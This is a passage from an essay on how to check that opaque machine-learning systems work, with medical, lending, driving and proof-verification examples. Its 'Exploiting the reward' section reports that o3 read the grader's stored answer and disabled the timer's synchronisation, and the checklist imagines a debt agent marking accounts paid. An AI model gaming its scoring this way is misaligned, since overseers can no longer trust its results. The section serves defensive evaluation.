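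The new model was readable and no less accurate than the alternatives. Accuracy here is measured by the usual metric, AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On 4,352 test patients, logistic regression scored 0.843, a random forest 0.846, boosted trees 0.849 and the new model 0.858. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, which puts them level with the new model. A later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, describes the new model as equal to the best of those networks. In the 1990s, the researchers had given up a good deal of accuracy to use a model they could check. On another of the project's datasets, logistic regression scored 0.77 and the networks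 0.86.

Ordinary outcome testing could not have caught the asthma fault. The asthmatics in the test set had also been to intensive care, so a model that rated them low-risk was right about them, and testing asthmatics separately would have given the same result. A useful test would need asthmatics whom doctors had treated as outpatients, and it would be unethical to send people home to find out. (A decision can also prevent anyone from seeing its outcome, as with prisoners who never get parole, but here the hospitals recorded every death.)

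A reviewer with access to the neural network could have changed "asthma" from no to yes and watched the predicted risk fall. This test needs no readable model, but somebody would have had to think of checking asthma, then chest pain, and so on. With the readable model, the researchers found problems they had not thought to look for, which is the best support in these cases for Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument.

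### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A *shortcut* is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has little to do with what the developers want the system to detect. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published neural networks that seemed to detect the disease accurately from chest X-rays. Most had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so a network could tell them apart by any systematic difference between the sources.

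DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a system that detects COVID-19 from X-rays. Other researchers had collected the 408 COVID-positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites, while the negative ones came from a single American hospital's collection of about 112,000. The networks they trained did well on new X-rays from the same sources, but their predictive performance fell by half on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

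The gap may have arisen because published X-rays tend to show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish patients had tested positive in a laboratory and might have had clear lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. The gap remained, and simpler models did no better.

To find out what the networks were using, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the corners of the image and the letters that radiographers add to mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers swapped these letters between a positive and a negative X-ray, which raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about a million in the negative image and lowered them by a factor of about 280 in the positive one. Swapping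 random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the odds, because patients in the positive set tended to be positioned that way.

The networks probably did not rely on shortcuts alone. The researchers trained a separate network to redraw negative X-rays so that they looked positive. It made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect, but it also altered the letters and the edges of the image.

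Testing on data from other hospitals caught most of this fault. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that such a test can miss shortcuts that work in both places. Suppose more men than women have COVID-19 in both countries. A network that can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray would then do better than chance in both, without detecting any disease. Patient positioning was one shortcut that did work on the Spanish data. To rule out such shortcuts by testing, a reviewer would need to match positive and negative X-rays for sex, position and equipment, or edit the images as DeGrave and colleagues did.

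Developers can also check a dataset before training a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each respond to one irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a "detective" can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found shortcuts based on both properties in COVIDx, a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. However, a detective can find only the shortcut it is built for. One of those three datasets was the source of the positive Spanish images, and networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained on the Spanish data also performed badly on images from elsewhere.

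The models seem not to have harmed patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", since doctors had laboratory tests and hospitals worry about liability. At least one of the models reached several hospitals, though possibly only for research.

### Models that tie in testing and differ in use

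DeGrave's team audited hundreds of models. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they did so because the same training instructions can produce a range of models, depending on chance.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this problem more broadly in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could return many functions that do equally well on held-out cases from the same source. Training gives no grounds for preferring one of these functions to another, so which one it returns depends on details such as the random initial weights.

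One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is how fast the disease spreads and $D$ is how many days a person stays infectious. Growth is 0.1 a day when $\beta$ is 0.3 and $D$ is 5, and also when $\beta$ is 0.15 and $D$ is 20. Both versions fit the early data perfectly, but at the peak about 6% of the population is infected in the first and about 30% in the second. More early case counts would not help a health minister choose between them, but a study of how long patients stay infectious would.

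With underspecification, a sound model and an unsound one score equally well on the test set. The fault in the pneumonia data was different, because the misleading pattern improved predictions on the test set and any accurate model would tend to learn it.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. Accuracy on the usual test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the usual test poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated images.

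The researchers found a similar effect in a system that detects diabetic eye disease. Ten copies performed almost identically on photographs from familiar types of camera but varied more on a type missing from the training data. Copies of a system for diagnosing skin conditions varied more in performance on one of the darker skin types than overall, though the researchers treat that result as exploratory.

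Simple models can have the same problem. The researchers also built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from a person's genes, each using different representatives from groups of genetic variants that tend to occur together. The models all did about equally well on British people, but their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds and was only weakly related to their performance on British people (a rank correlation of 0.135). Although a linear model's weights are easy to read, they would not have shown which version would work on other populations.

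Outcome testing can catch this fault if the test data come from the new camera or the new population, and if someone reports the results for each group separately. The test has to use the exact copy that will go into service, so a hospital that installs a retrained copy has to test that one too. The problem may be easy to fix. In a test of how well language models judge the similarity of sentences, copies with nearly the same accuracy differed widely in how much they relied on stereotypes about men's and women's jobs, so a developer could have kept one of the less biased copies.

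### Exploiting the reward

Systems that write and run code can also interfere with the scoring. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, documented this in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software worked out the correct answer, compared it with the program's output and timed the program. o3 instead wrote code that searched the running scoring software for the correct answer and returned it. The code also disabled the command that made the timer wait for the chip to finish.

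METR found such exploits in about 30% of o3's attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks, but in under 1% of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks. A likely reason for the difference is that o3 could see all of the scoring code in the first set. The outcome METR wanted would have been clear to a programmer, but o3 exploited the code meant to check for it.

More testing with the same scoring software could not have caught this, because the exploit produced excellent scores. Running the submitted program on fresh inputs would have caught it, provided the correct answers and the clock were on a separate machine that the program could not reach. METR found the exploits by examining records of the model's actions. Stuhlmüller and Byun had warned about this kind of tampering.

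### The order of the checks

A reviewer should begin with checks that need no model at all, since a mistake in the label or the data makes the later results hard to interpret. If one of the first four checks turns up a serious fault, the developers should correct it and train again before the reviewer goes on. For the lender, the order would be:

1. Write down in ordinary words what the organisation wants and compare it with the label. The lender might want borrowers who can repay without hardship, but its label shows only that they repaid.
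2. Find a second measure of the same thing, and check whether people with the same label or score also do equally well on that measure, group by group. The lender could look at missed rent payments or at new borrowing from more expensive lenders.
3. Ask how each record came about. If staff phoned borrowers with a history of late payment every month, those borrowers may look safe only because of the calls. If the defaults came from one branch's files and the repaid loans from another's, a network could learn to recognise the branch.
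4. Fit an interpretable model to the same data and ask experienced loan officers to look for effects that run the wrong way. The lender need not use this model for its decisions. It can reveal a fault in the data, but a clean result does not show that the black box has learned nothing worse.
5. Test the black box itself on loans from another region or year, and report the results by group. Then change details that should not matter, such as the format of an address, and see whether the score moves.
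6. Train several copies with different random seeds and repeat the fifth check on each. Keep a copy that passes, and test again whenever the lender retrains it.
7. If the system can take actions, put the scoring software and the records where it can't alter them, and read through some of its best-scoring runs. The lender's network only produces a number, so it can skip this. An AI agent that collected debts and could edit the accounts might learn to mark them as paid.

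## Showing by testing alone that an opaque system works

Suppose the lender has run these checks and found no fault in its label or data. Its staff still can't follow how the network scores an applicant, so they have to decide whether good test results alone are enough. The best-known argument that such results can be enough comes from medicine.

### Medicines that nobody can explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century without being sure why it works. In 2019, Alex John London used these examples to argue against a blanket requirement for explanations in medical AI. Critics object that a neural network has no theory of disease behind it, learns associations rather than causes and can't give its reasons. London replies that the same is true of much of medicine. A doctor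 who adjusts a treatment for an elderly patient with two other illnesses often goes beyond the evidence from trials and relies on associations that colleagues cannot inspect.

London also points out that explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) describes a deadlier mistake. Doctors expected drugs that suppress extra heartbeats to prevent sudden deaths after a heart attack. Their reasoning was plausible, but a trial showed that it was incomplete. Researchers randomly assigned 1,827 patients to the drugs or a placebo and stopped the drugs after ten months, when 4.5% of the patients on two of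 the drugs had died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those on the placebo.

London concludes that careful testing is better evidence than an explanation where causal knowledge is incomplete, and that preferring a simpler but less accurate model can lead to deaths. Others reply that a less accurate model may serve patients better if doctors can understand it. London's argument does not cover fields like structural engineering, where the theory is good enough to predict whether a bridge will stand. *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), a blog post, quotes a similar argument from a Lancet article about acetaminophen (paracetamol). Scientists still disagree about how the drug relieves pain, but many randomised trials have shown that it is safe and effective.

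Alex John London wants regulators to limit each black-box system to the tasks on which it has been validated, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He does not argue for trusting black boxes in general. Researchers should compare each system with existing care in prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start of the study, and hospitals should keep auditing it afterwards.

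London therefore thinks the danger in the asthma case came from using a model for a decision nobody had tested it for, not from opacity. That is correct, but researchers needed a readable model to find the problem. Limiting a system to validated uses protects patients only if somebody notices when a proposed use is new.

### Computational reliabilism

London's argument needs an account of why someone is justified in believing a result when they can't follow the process that produced it. Durán and Formanek offered one for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019), and Durán and Jongsma applied it to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). This view, called computational reliabilism, holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if the system is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time.

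In one of their examples, a black box calculates chemotherapy doses. The staff do not need to know how it arrives at a dose, but they do need evidence that it is reliable. Four kinds of evidence count:

- Verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether a result depends on some arbitrary feature of the model.
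- The record of past successes and failures in building and using such systems.
- The judgment of experts in the field.

Durán and Jongsma add that a second algorithm that shows how the first works would not settle whether staff should trust the first, because they would then need a reason to trust the second. This is a good point about post hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to interpretable models.

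Computational reliabilism is more useful for identifying what counts as evidence that a system is reliable than for deciding how much evidence is enough. Its standard is that a system gives trustworthy results "most of the time," which is a low bar. In the lender's records, a function that predicts repayment for everybody is right 90% of the time but is useless for choosing borrowers. The formal definition is also weak, since it requires only that a reliable system be more likely to give trustworthy results next time than an unreliable one that got lucky.

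*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) doesn't treat high accuracy as sufficient to show that an opaque system is reliable. Its example is a neural network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people. The network had an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original result was not just overfitting. Durán still holds that nobody would be justified in believing that someone is a criminal because of their facial features, however accurately the network sorts the photographs. The indicators of reliability therefore have to include scientific practice and the scrutiny of other researchers.

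That seems right, but it brings back part of what London hoped to do without, because a reviewer now has to judge whether it makes sense for these inputs to predict this outcome, as Kroll's reviewers did about borrowers' clothes. The reviewer can't judge this from test scores, but doesn't need to trace the network's computation either.

Even a reliable result does not determine what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a system that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both could say they were putting safety first. Holm (2023) argues in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* that validation is not enough when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. A patient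 will want to know, for example, why a system recommends removing both of their breasts.

### Other patients and later years

The most serious objection to relying on trials is that they cover only the people who took part, at the time they took part. Howick and colleagues cite benoxaprofen, a drug that did well in trials on people aged 18 to 65 and then killed a significant number of elderly patients when doctors began to prescribe it routinely. Researchers sometimes exclude up to 90% of potentially eligible patients from a trial. *Randomised trials in context* summarises the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's argument that a successful trial shows that a treatment helped some participants, and that using it on other people requires further evidence.

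Howick and colleagues think that knowing how a treatment works rarely supplies that evidence. To know that the drug will act in the same way in older patients, doctors have to know how it acts in older patients, and if they knew that, they would hardly need the original trial. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle, and his solution is to compare only the stages of the process where the two groups are most likely to differ. That can work, but only if someone has identified the relevant stages, and the doctors who prescribed the heart drugs had missed one. The objection therefore counts against relying on explanations as well as trials.

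Test results from one site are less likely to hold at another for machine learning than for drugs. A tablet contains the same compound in every hospital, whereas a model's inputs depend on local cameras, record-keeping and staff. Google Health tried out a system for detecting diabetic eye disease in eleven clinics in Thailand. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (Genin and Grote, 2021) reports that the system accepted only high-quality photographs. Many clinics had poor lighting, so it rejected more than a fifth of the images, and staff had to ask those patients to come back another day. A measure of accuracy on the accepted images would have left these patients out. Developers also retrain models, after which earlier test results may no longer apply.

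Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, think London's comparison holds if people are clear about what drug trials establish. A series of trials shows that a drug works, at which doses, for which patients and for which outcomes, and where it stops working. Ratti and Zuchowski want developers to keep a similar record for each model. It would cover where the training data came from, which equipment and users the system needs, how they measured performance and why they chose those measures, and what the system is for. A hospital could then compare its own circumstances with the recorded ones.

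This is a sensible improvement on a single accuracy figure, but opacity limits how much it helps. One of their examples is a model that learned to diagnose COVID-19 from symptoms such as cough, fever and loss of smell. As the virus mutates, those symptoms may become less common among people who have it, which would make the model less accurate. A hospital can anticipate this only if it knows that the model relies on those symptoms. Otherwise it has to keep testing the model and will find out only after some patients have been misdiagnosed.

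### How many tests are enough

Suppose a system has run on $n$ cases without a failure. Its failure rate could be zero, or it could be small enough for the testers to have been lucky. If the system fails with probability $p$ on each case, and the cases are independent, then the chance of no failures in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

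$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system handles $n$ test cases without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no more than about 3/$n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, and showing 1 in a million takes about 3 million. A lender that handles 100 applications a day would see 3,000 in a month, but would need 82 years to see 3 million. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/$n$, so testers would need roughly 4,700 cases to establish the 1-in-1,000 rate. For 99% confidence with no failures, the bound is about 4.6/$n$.

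Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it, and it also works for subgroups such as age groups. Large totals can mislead about a subgroup. If 150 of the 3,000 cases were people over 80, the upper bound for that group is 3/150, or 1 in 50. If none were over 80, as with benoxaprofen, the rule gives no bound for that group.

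The rule also assumes that the testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no reported harms to ask how thorough the search for harms was. If the testers would notice only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/$n$. The rule also requires the cases to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 cases are X-rays of 300 patients, ten each, and a system that misreads one of a patient's X-rays usually misreads the other nine. The test then provides little more information than 300 independent cases would, and the bound is closer to 1 in 100 than 1 in 1,000.

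### Evidence from driving

Road deaths are so rare that showing by testing alone that driverless cars are safe takes a great deal of driving. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, calculates how much from the American death rate, then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles, without a single death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so testing produces evidence about them far sooner.

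Waymo's driverless cars have now gone nearly that far. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) describes the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. This is strong evidence about injuries on the kinds of road where the cars did most of their driving, but much weaker evidence about deaths. Even with no deaths, 270 million miles would barely be enough to show that the cars' death rate is no worse than the average Kalra and Paddock used, which includes country roads and other conditions city taxis seldom meet.

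On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year but kept its cars running on city streets. The company says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. If so, these incidents do not count as injury crashes, so the company's safety figure would be the same even if they had happened every week.

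An average can also hide a higher crash rate in one kind of driving. Imagine a fleet that does 2% of its miles on freeways and crashes there three times as often as human drivers, but has only 12% of the human crash rate on other roads. If human drivers crash equally often on both, the fleet's overall rate is 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.12, or about 0.18 of the human rate. That is 82% fewer crashes, the same as Waymo's figure. (These numbers are invented, and Waymo's freeway crash rate may well be low.)

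The fact that several cars made the same mistake also matters. Cars with the same software are likely to misjudge an unusual situation in the same way, while human drivers tend to misjudge it in different ways. A million miles driven by one fleet therefore provide less evidence about unusual situations than a million separate trials would. Testers can make up for some of this by reporting results for each type of road and by staging closures, crashes and police stops on a test track or in simulation, though they can stage only the situations they think of.

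### A trial in Sweden and a warning system in Michigan

In most medical uses, the system advises a doctor who can ignore it, so *Ethics of AI in Medicine* recommends testing the AI and its users together. Genin and Grote describe a study of skin cancer diagnosis. Less experienced doctors tended to accept the AI's advice even when they had been confident of their own answer, and they benefited considerably. Experienced doctors gained only a little, and did worse when they gave up a diagnosis they had been confident about. A trial with mostly junior doctors would therefore overestimate the benefit to a hospital with mostly senior ones. Several of the early trials involved four to eight doctors.

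Doctors may also concentrate harder while a system is new, so Genin and Grote recommend running trials for longer than a few weeks. They also warn against measuring accuracy instead of patients' health. A system that finds more small growths in the bowel may prevent cancer, or it may just lead to more biopsies and unnecessary treatment.

A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening avoided several of these problems. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results. The researchers randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups. In one, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, which is standard practice. In the other, software scored each examination for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the examinations, and two read those with the highest scores.

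The radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those who did not, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer, a medical news site.

Detecting more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, since some tumours would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore chose as their main outcome the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. These often grow fast, and they include tumours that the radiologists missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a reduction of 12%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the results were compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. But they ruled out an increase of more than 20%,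 which was the condition the researchers had set in advance for accepting the new method.

This is close to what London asked for. The researchers compared the software with existing care, on real patients, and measured something that matters to them. Nobody had to explain how the software scored an X-ray. The result covers one product, used alongside radiologists in one country's screening programme, and doesn't show that the software could replace the radiologists or that fewer women will die.

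Epic, which sells electronic record systems, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis. Epic developed the model on data from three health systems and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. They obtained a much worse AUC of 0.63.

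Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. With the alert set at a level within Epic's recommended range, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of them. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709, about two-thirds, and only about one alert in eight was correct. The researchers also checked whether the model flagged cases that doctors had not noticed. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or 7% of the sepsis cases.

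The model was a logistic regression, which is simple enough to read, but it was opaque because Epic kept it secret. Publishing the weights would have let outsiders look for odd effects, but they would still have needed data from Michigan's patients to calculate the AUC there. A hospital can run this kind of test on its own past records before it switches on any alerts, and the test costs far less than a randomised trial. Here, testing exposed the problem only after hundreds of hospitals had the model.

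### Results that can be checked one by one

These tests estimate how often a system is right. That average hardly matters for tasks where people can check each result as it arrives. Factoring 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm the answer 83 × 97 in a minute, whether it came from a mathematician, a neural network or a guess.

A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Lean, a widely used proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) notes that the refutation came with a proof in Lean. People can therefore be sure that the argument is correct without knowing how the model found it. They may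 still want to understand it, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

The same technique works for software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude model wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, after fixing bugs in some of them. Such work used to be very slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

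A proof guarantees only the statement it proves. One of Claude's proofs shows that single-threaded test programs for RISC-V chips, built from a particular library, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that run several threads at once, and a program that never crashes can still give the wrong answer. A statement can also be too weak without anyone noticing. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list of names, and for a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same names as the input. Checking that the statement captures what the developer wants is the same job as checking a label or a loss function, and the proof checker can't do it.

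Few decisions about people or the physical world can be proved correct, because that depends on facts that no computer can derive from the input. Whether an applicant will repay a loan depends on events over the next few years. A biopsy can confirm cancer after a suspicious mammogram, but doctors don't take biopsies from women whose mammograms look clear, so they learn about missed cancers much later or not at all. For the premature baby, there may be no single correct answer to check, because doctors disagree about which risk is worse.

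Where there is no proof, a second method can sometimes partly check an opaque system's results. Astronomers can't visit a black hole to check a picture of it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) argues that astronomers should trust opaque machine learning only where other methods independently check its results, and that in those cases they have little need for an explanation. The second method has to be able to fail in a different way from the first. Two loan models trained on the same records would probably make the same mistake about borrowers who repaid only by missing their rent.

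One can also prove that a system has a particular property without proving that its decisions are right. The lender might be able to prove that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score when everything else stays the same. The proof would cover every possible applicant, which no amount of sampling can do, and would rule out one kind of absurd refusal. But it would not show that the scores are accurate, since a network that gave everybody the same score would also have this property.

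## Finding out whether a black box is needed

Even if the lender's network passes its tests, the lender should at least look for a model that its staff can understand. Such a model might pass the same tests, and then the lender would have no reason to use a network that nobody can follow.

### Rudin's argument

Organisations that worry about opacity often keep the black box and add a post hoc explanation, usually a simpler model that imitates the original. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that such explanations must sometimes be wrong. If the imitation always agreed with the original, a lender could use it instead. So if the lender needs the original, any imitation will be wrong about some applicants. One that agrees with the original 90% of the time misstates its decision for one applicant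 in ten. Even when the two agree, they may have used different inputs.

This reasoning doesn't cover every kind of explanation. For example, a lender can say with complete accuracy that an applicant would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt, without imitating the rest of the network. Rudin objects that the smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person, and that such statements don't help anyone combine the score with facts the model lacks.

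Rudin thinks a lender that accepts imperfect explanations in return for a more accurate model often won't get one. When the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age, income or number of past arrests, neural networks and random forests often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) describes a system Rudin began working on in 2007 to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes. The data included dispatchers' typed notes and nineteenth-century cable records. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, but the power company's engineers could read the simpler models, and their comments helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

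If explanations are unreliable and black boxes are often no more accurate than interpretable models, whoever proposes a black box should have to show that it is needed. Rudin suggests two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter rule would ban a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker rule would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task.

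*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) states the strict rule as requiring the organisation to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. That is nearly impossible, because a search that finds no such model may just have been a poor search. The reporting rule is more practical, since any company can produce the figures and a buyer can judge whether the difference is worth paying for. Without some rule, many companies won't look for an interpretable model, because these models take more time and expertise to build, and a company that charges for each prediction would lose money if its customers could work out the predictions by hand.

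### Why a simple model often exists

Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the *Rashomon set* as all the functions whose average loss is within a small margin, $\theta$, of the best one's:

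$$R(\theta)=\{h\in\mathcal{H}:\hat{L}(h,S)\le\hat{L}(\hat{h},S)+\theta\}$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of functions being considered, and $\hat{h}$ is the one with the lowest average loss on the training set $S$. Suppose $\hat{h}$ is the lender's network, which makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 loans. If $\theta$ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every function in $\mathcal{H}$ that makes at most 60 mistakes. The income cut-off makes 80, so it is included only if the lender raises $\theta$ to at least 0.03.

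A large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model if every complicated function has a simple one within a certain distance, meaning that their predictions differ only slightly. A set large enough to contain everything within that distance of some complicated function must also contain its simple neighbour. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) illustrates this with a set that has room for several such regions, each with a simple model inside. The assumption fails for recognising faces from pixels, because no short list of rules comes close to a function that can do this, however many good networks can.

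Noise tends to enlarge the set of models that do about equally well. If 100 applicants have identical records and 80 of them repay, no function of those records can be right about more than 80 of them, however complex it is. Noise also gives complicated functions more chance patterns to fit, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler functions, and a larger share of those do about equally well. Rudin contrasts such problems with recognising objects in photographs, where identical pictures always contain the same objects and complex networks dominate.

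Analysts can rarely list the whole set of models that perform about equally well, but Semenova and colleagues offer a quick way to judge whether it is large. If several standard methods perform about equally well on the same data without overfitting, the set is probably large and a search for an interpretable model is worth the effort. They also fitted increasingly complex decision trees or polynomials to 52 datasets, and in all 52 the training error fell at first and then levelled off.

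D'Amour's team found that models with equal scores on the usual test can still behave differently on new data, so the lender has to test an interpretable model as thoroughly as it would test the network.

### Three rules against 137 questions

The best-known comparison concerns COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the score runs from 1 to 10 and draws on 137 questions, such as how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. Equivant, the company that owns COMPAS, keeps the formula secret. Rudin compared it with a model that fits in two sentences. The model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Otherwise, it predicts no arrest.

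The two had similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests on data from Broward County, Florida. *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an article on the business school website INSEAD Knowledge, also mentions a model that used only age and criminal history and was at least as accurate as COMPAS.

An algorithm called CORELS chose the three rules by searching for the list $h$ that minimises

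$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[h(X_i)\neq Y_i]+\lambda\times\text{size}(h)$$

The first term is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, and $\text{size}(h)$ is the number of rules. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only when the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so the algorithm rules out most of them mathematically. It found the best list for the Broward data in under a minute.

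Short lists are also less likely to contain clerical errors. If staff mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms with 130 questions will contain at least one mistake.

COMPAS is nevertheless a poor test of whether complicated models are worth having. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could follow it if the company published it, so the rule list matched a model that was secret but not complicated. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a systematic review, is more useful because it found that logistic regression and random forests predict reoffending about equally well. The Rashomon set also seems to be large. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* describes 350 nearly optimal logistic regressions that researchers generated from six yes-or-no facts in the COMPAS data.

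Credit scoring is closer to the lender's problem. In 2018, FICO (formerly Fair, Isaac) ran a competition that required entrants to build a black box to predict defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an additive model that people could read in full. It won a prize, and Rudin reports that interpretable models did as well as the black boxes on FICO's data. Hoadley had reported much the same. But Hoadley's company sold scorecards, and Rudin builds interpretable models, so comparisons by other researchers matter.

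### What interpretable models give up

Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp and colleagues compared interpretable models with black boxes on 90 public datasets, all tables with a yes-or-no outcome. They counted decision trees, rule lists and logistic regressions as interpretable only if the model had at most seven parts. The black boxes were neural networks, random forests, support vector machines and very large versions of the interpretable models.

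In the INSEAD Knowledge article, researchers from the study write that people could use an interpretable model without losing accuracy on almost 70% of the datasets. But in the study itself, the best black box scored higher than the best interpretable model on 62 of the 90 datasets (69%). The gap was small on most datasets and very large on a few, so the article's claim holds only if a small loss counts as no loss. The gap tended to be smaller on noisier data, as Rudin would expect. The limit of seven parts is strict, however, and the researchers didn't test additive models with curves, like the one Caruana's team used for pneumonia. Such models might have beaten the best black box on some of the 62 datasets.

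The size of the gap also depends on how people measure accuracy. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues used records of 1,044 Portuguese students to predict who would fail, and records of 21,613 houses in King County, Washington, to predict which would sell for at least $645,000. They assumed that a school could tutor only a quarter of its students and tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they measured precision among the highest-ranked quarter of cases, meaning the share that really were failing students or expensive houses.

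| Task and measure | Best black box | Best interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Students, overall accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
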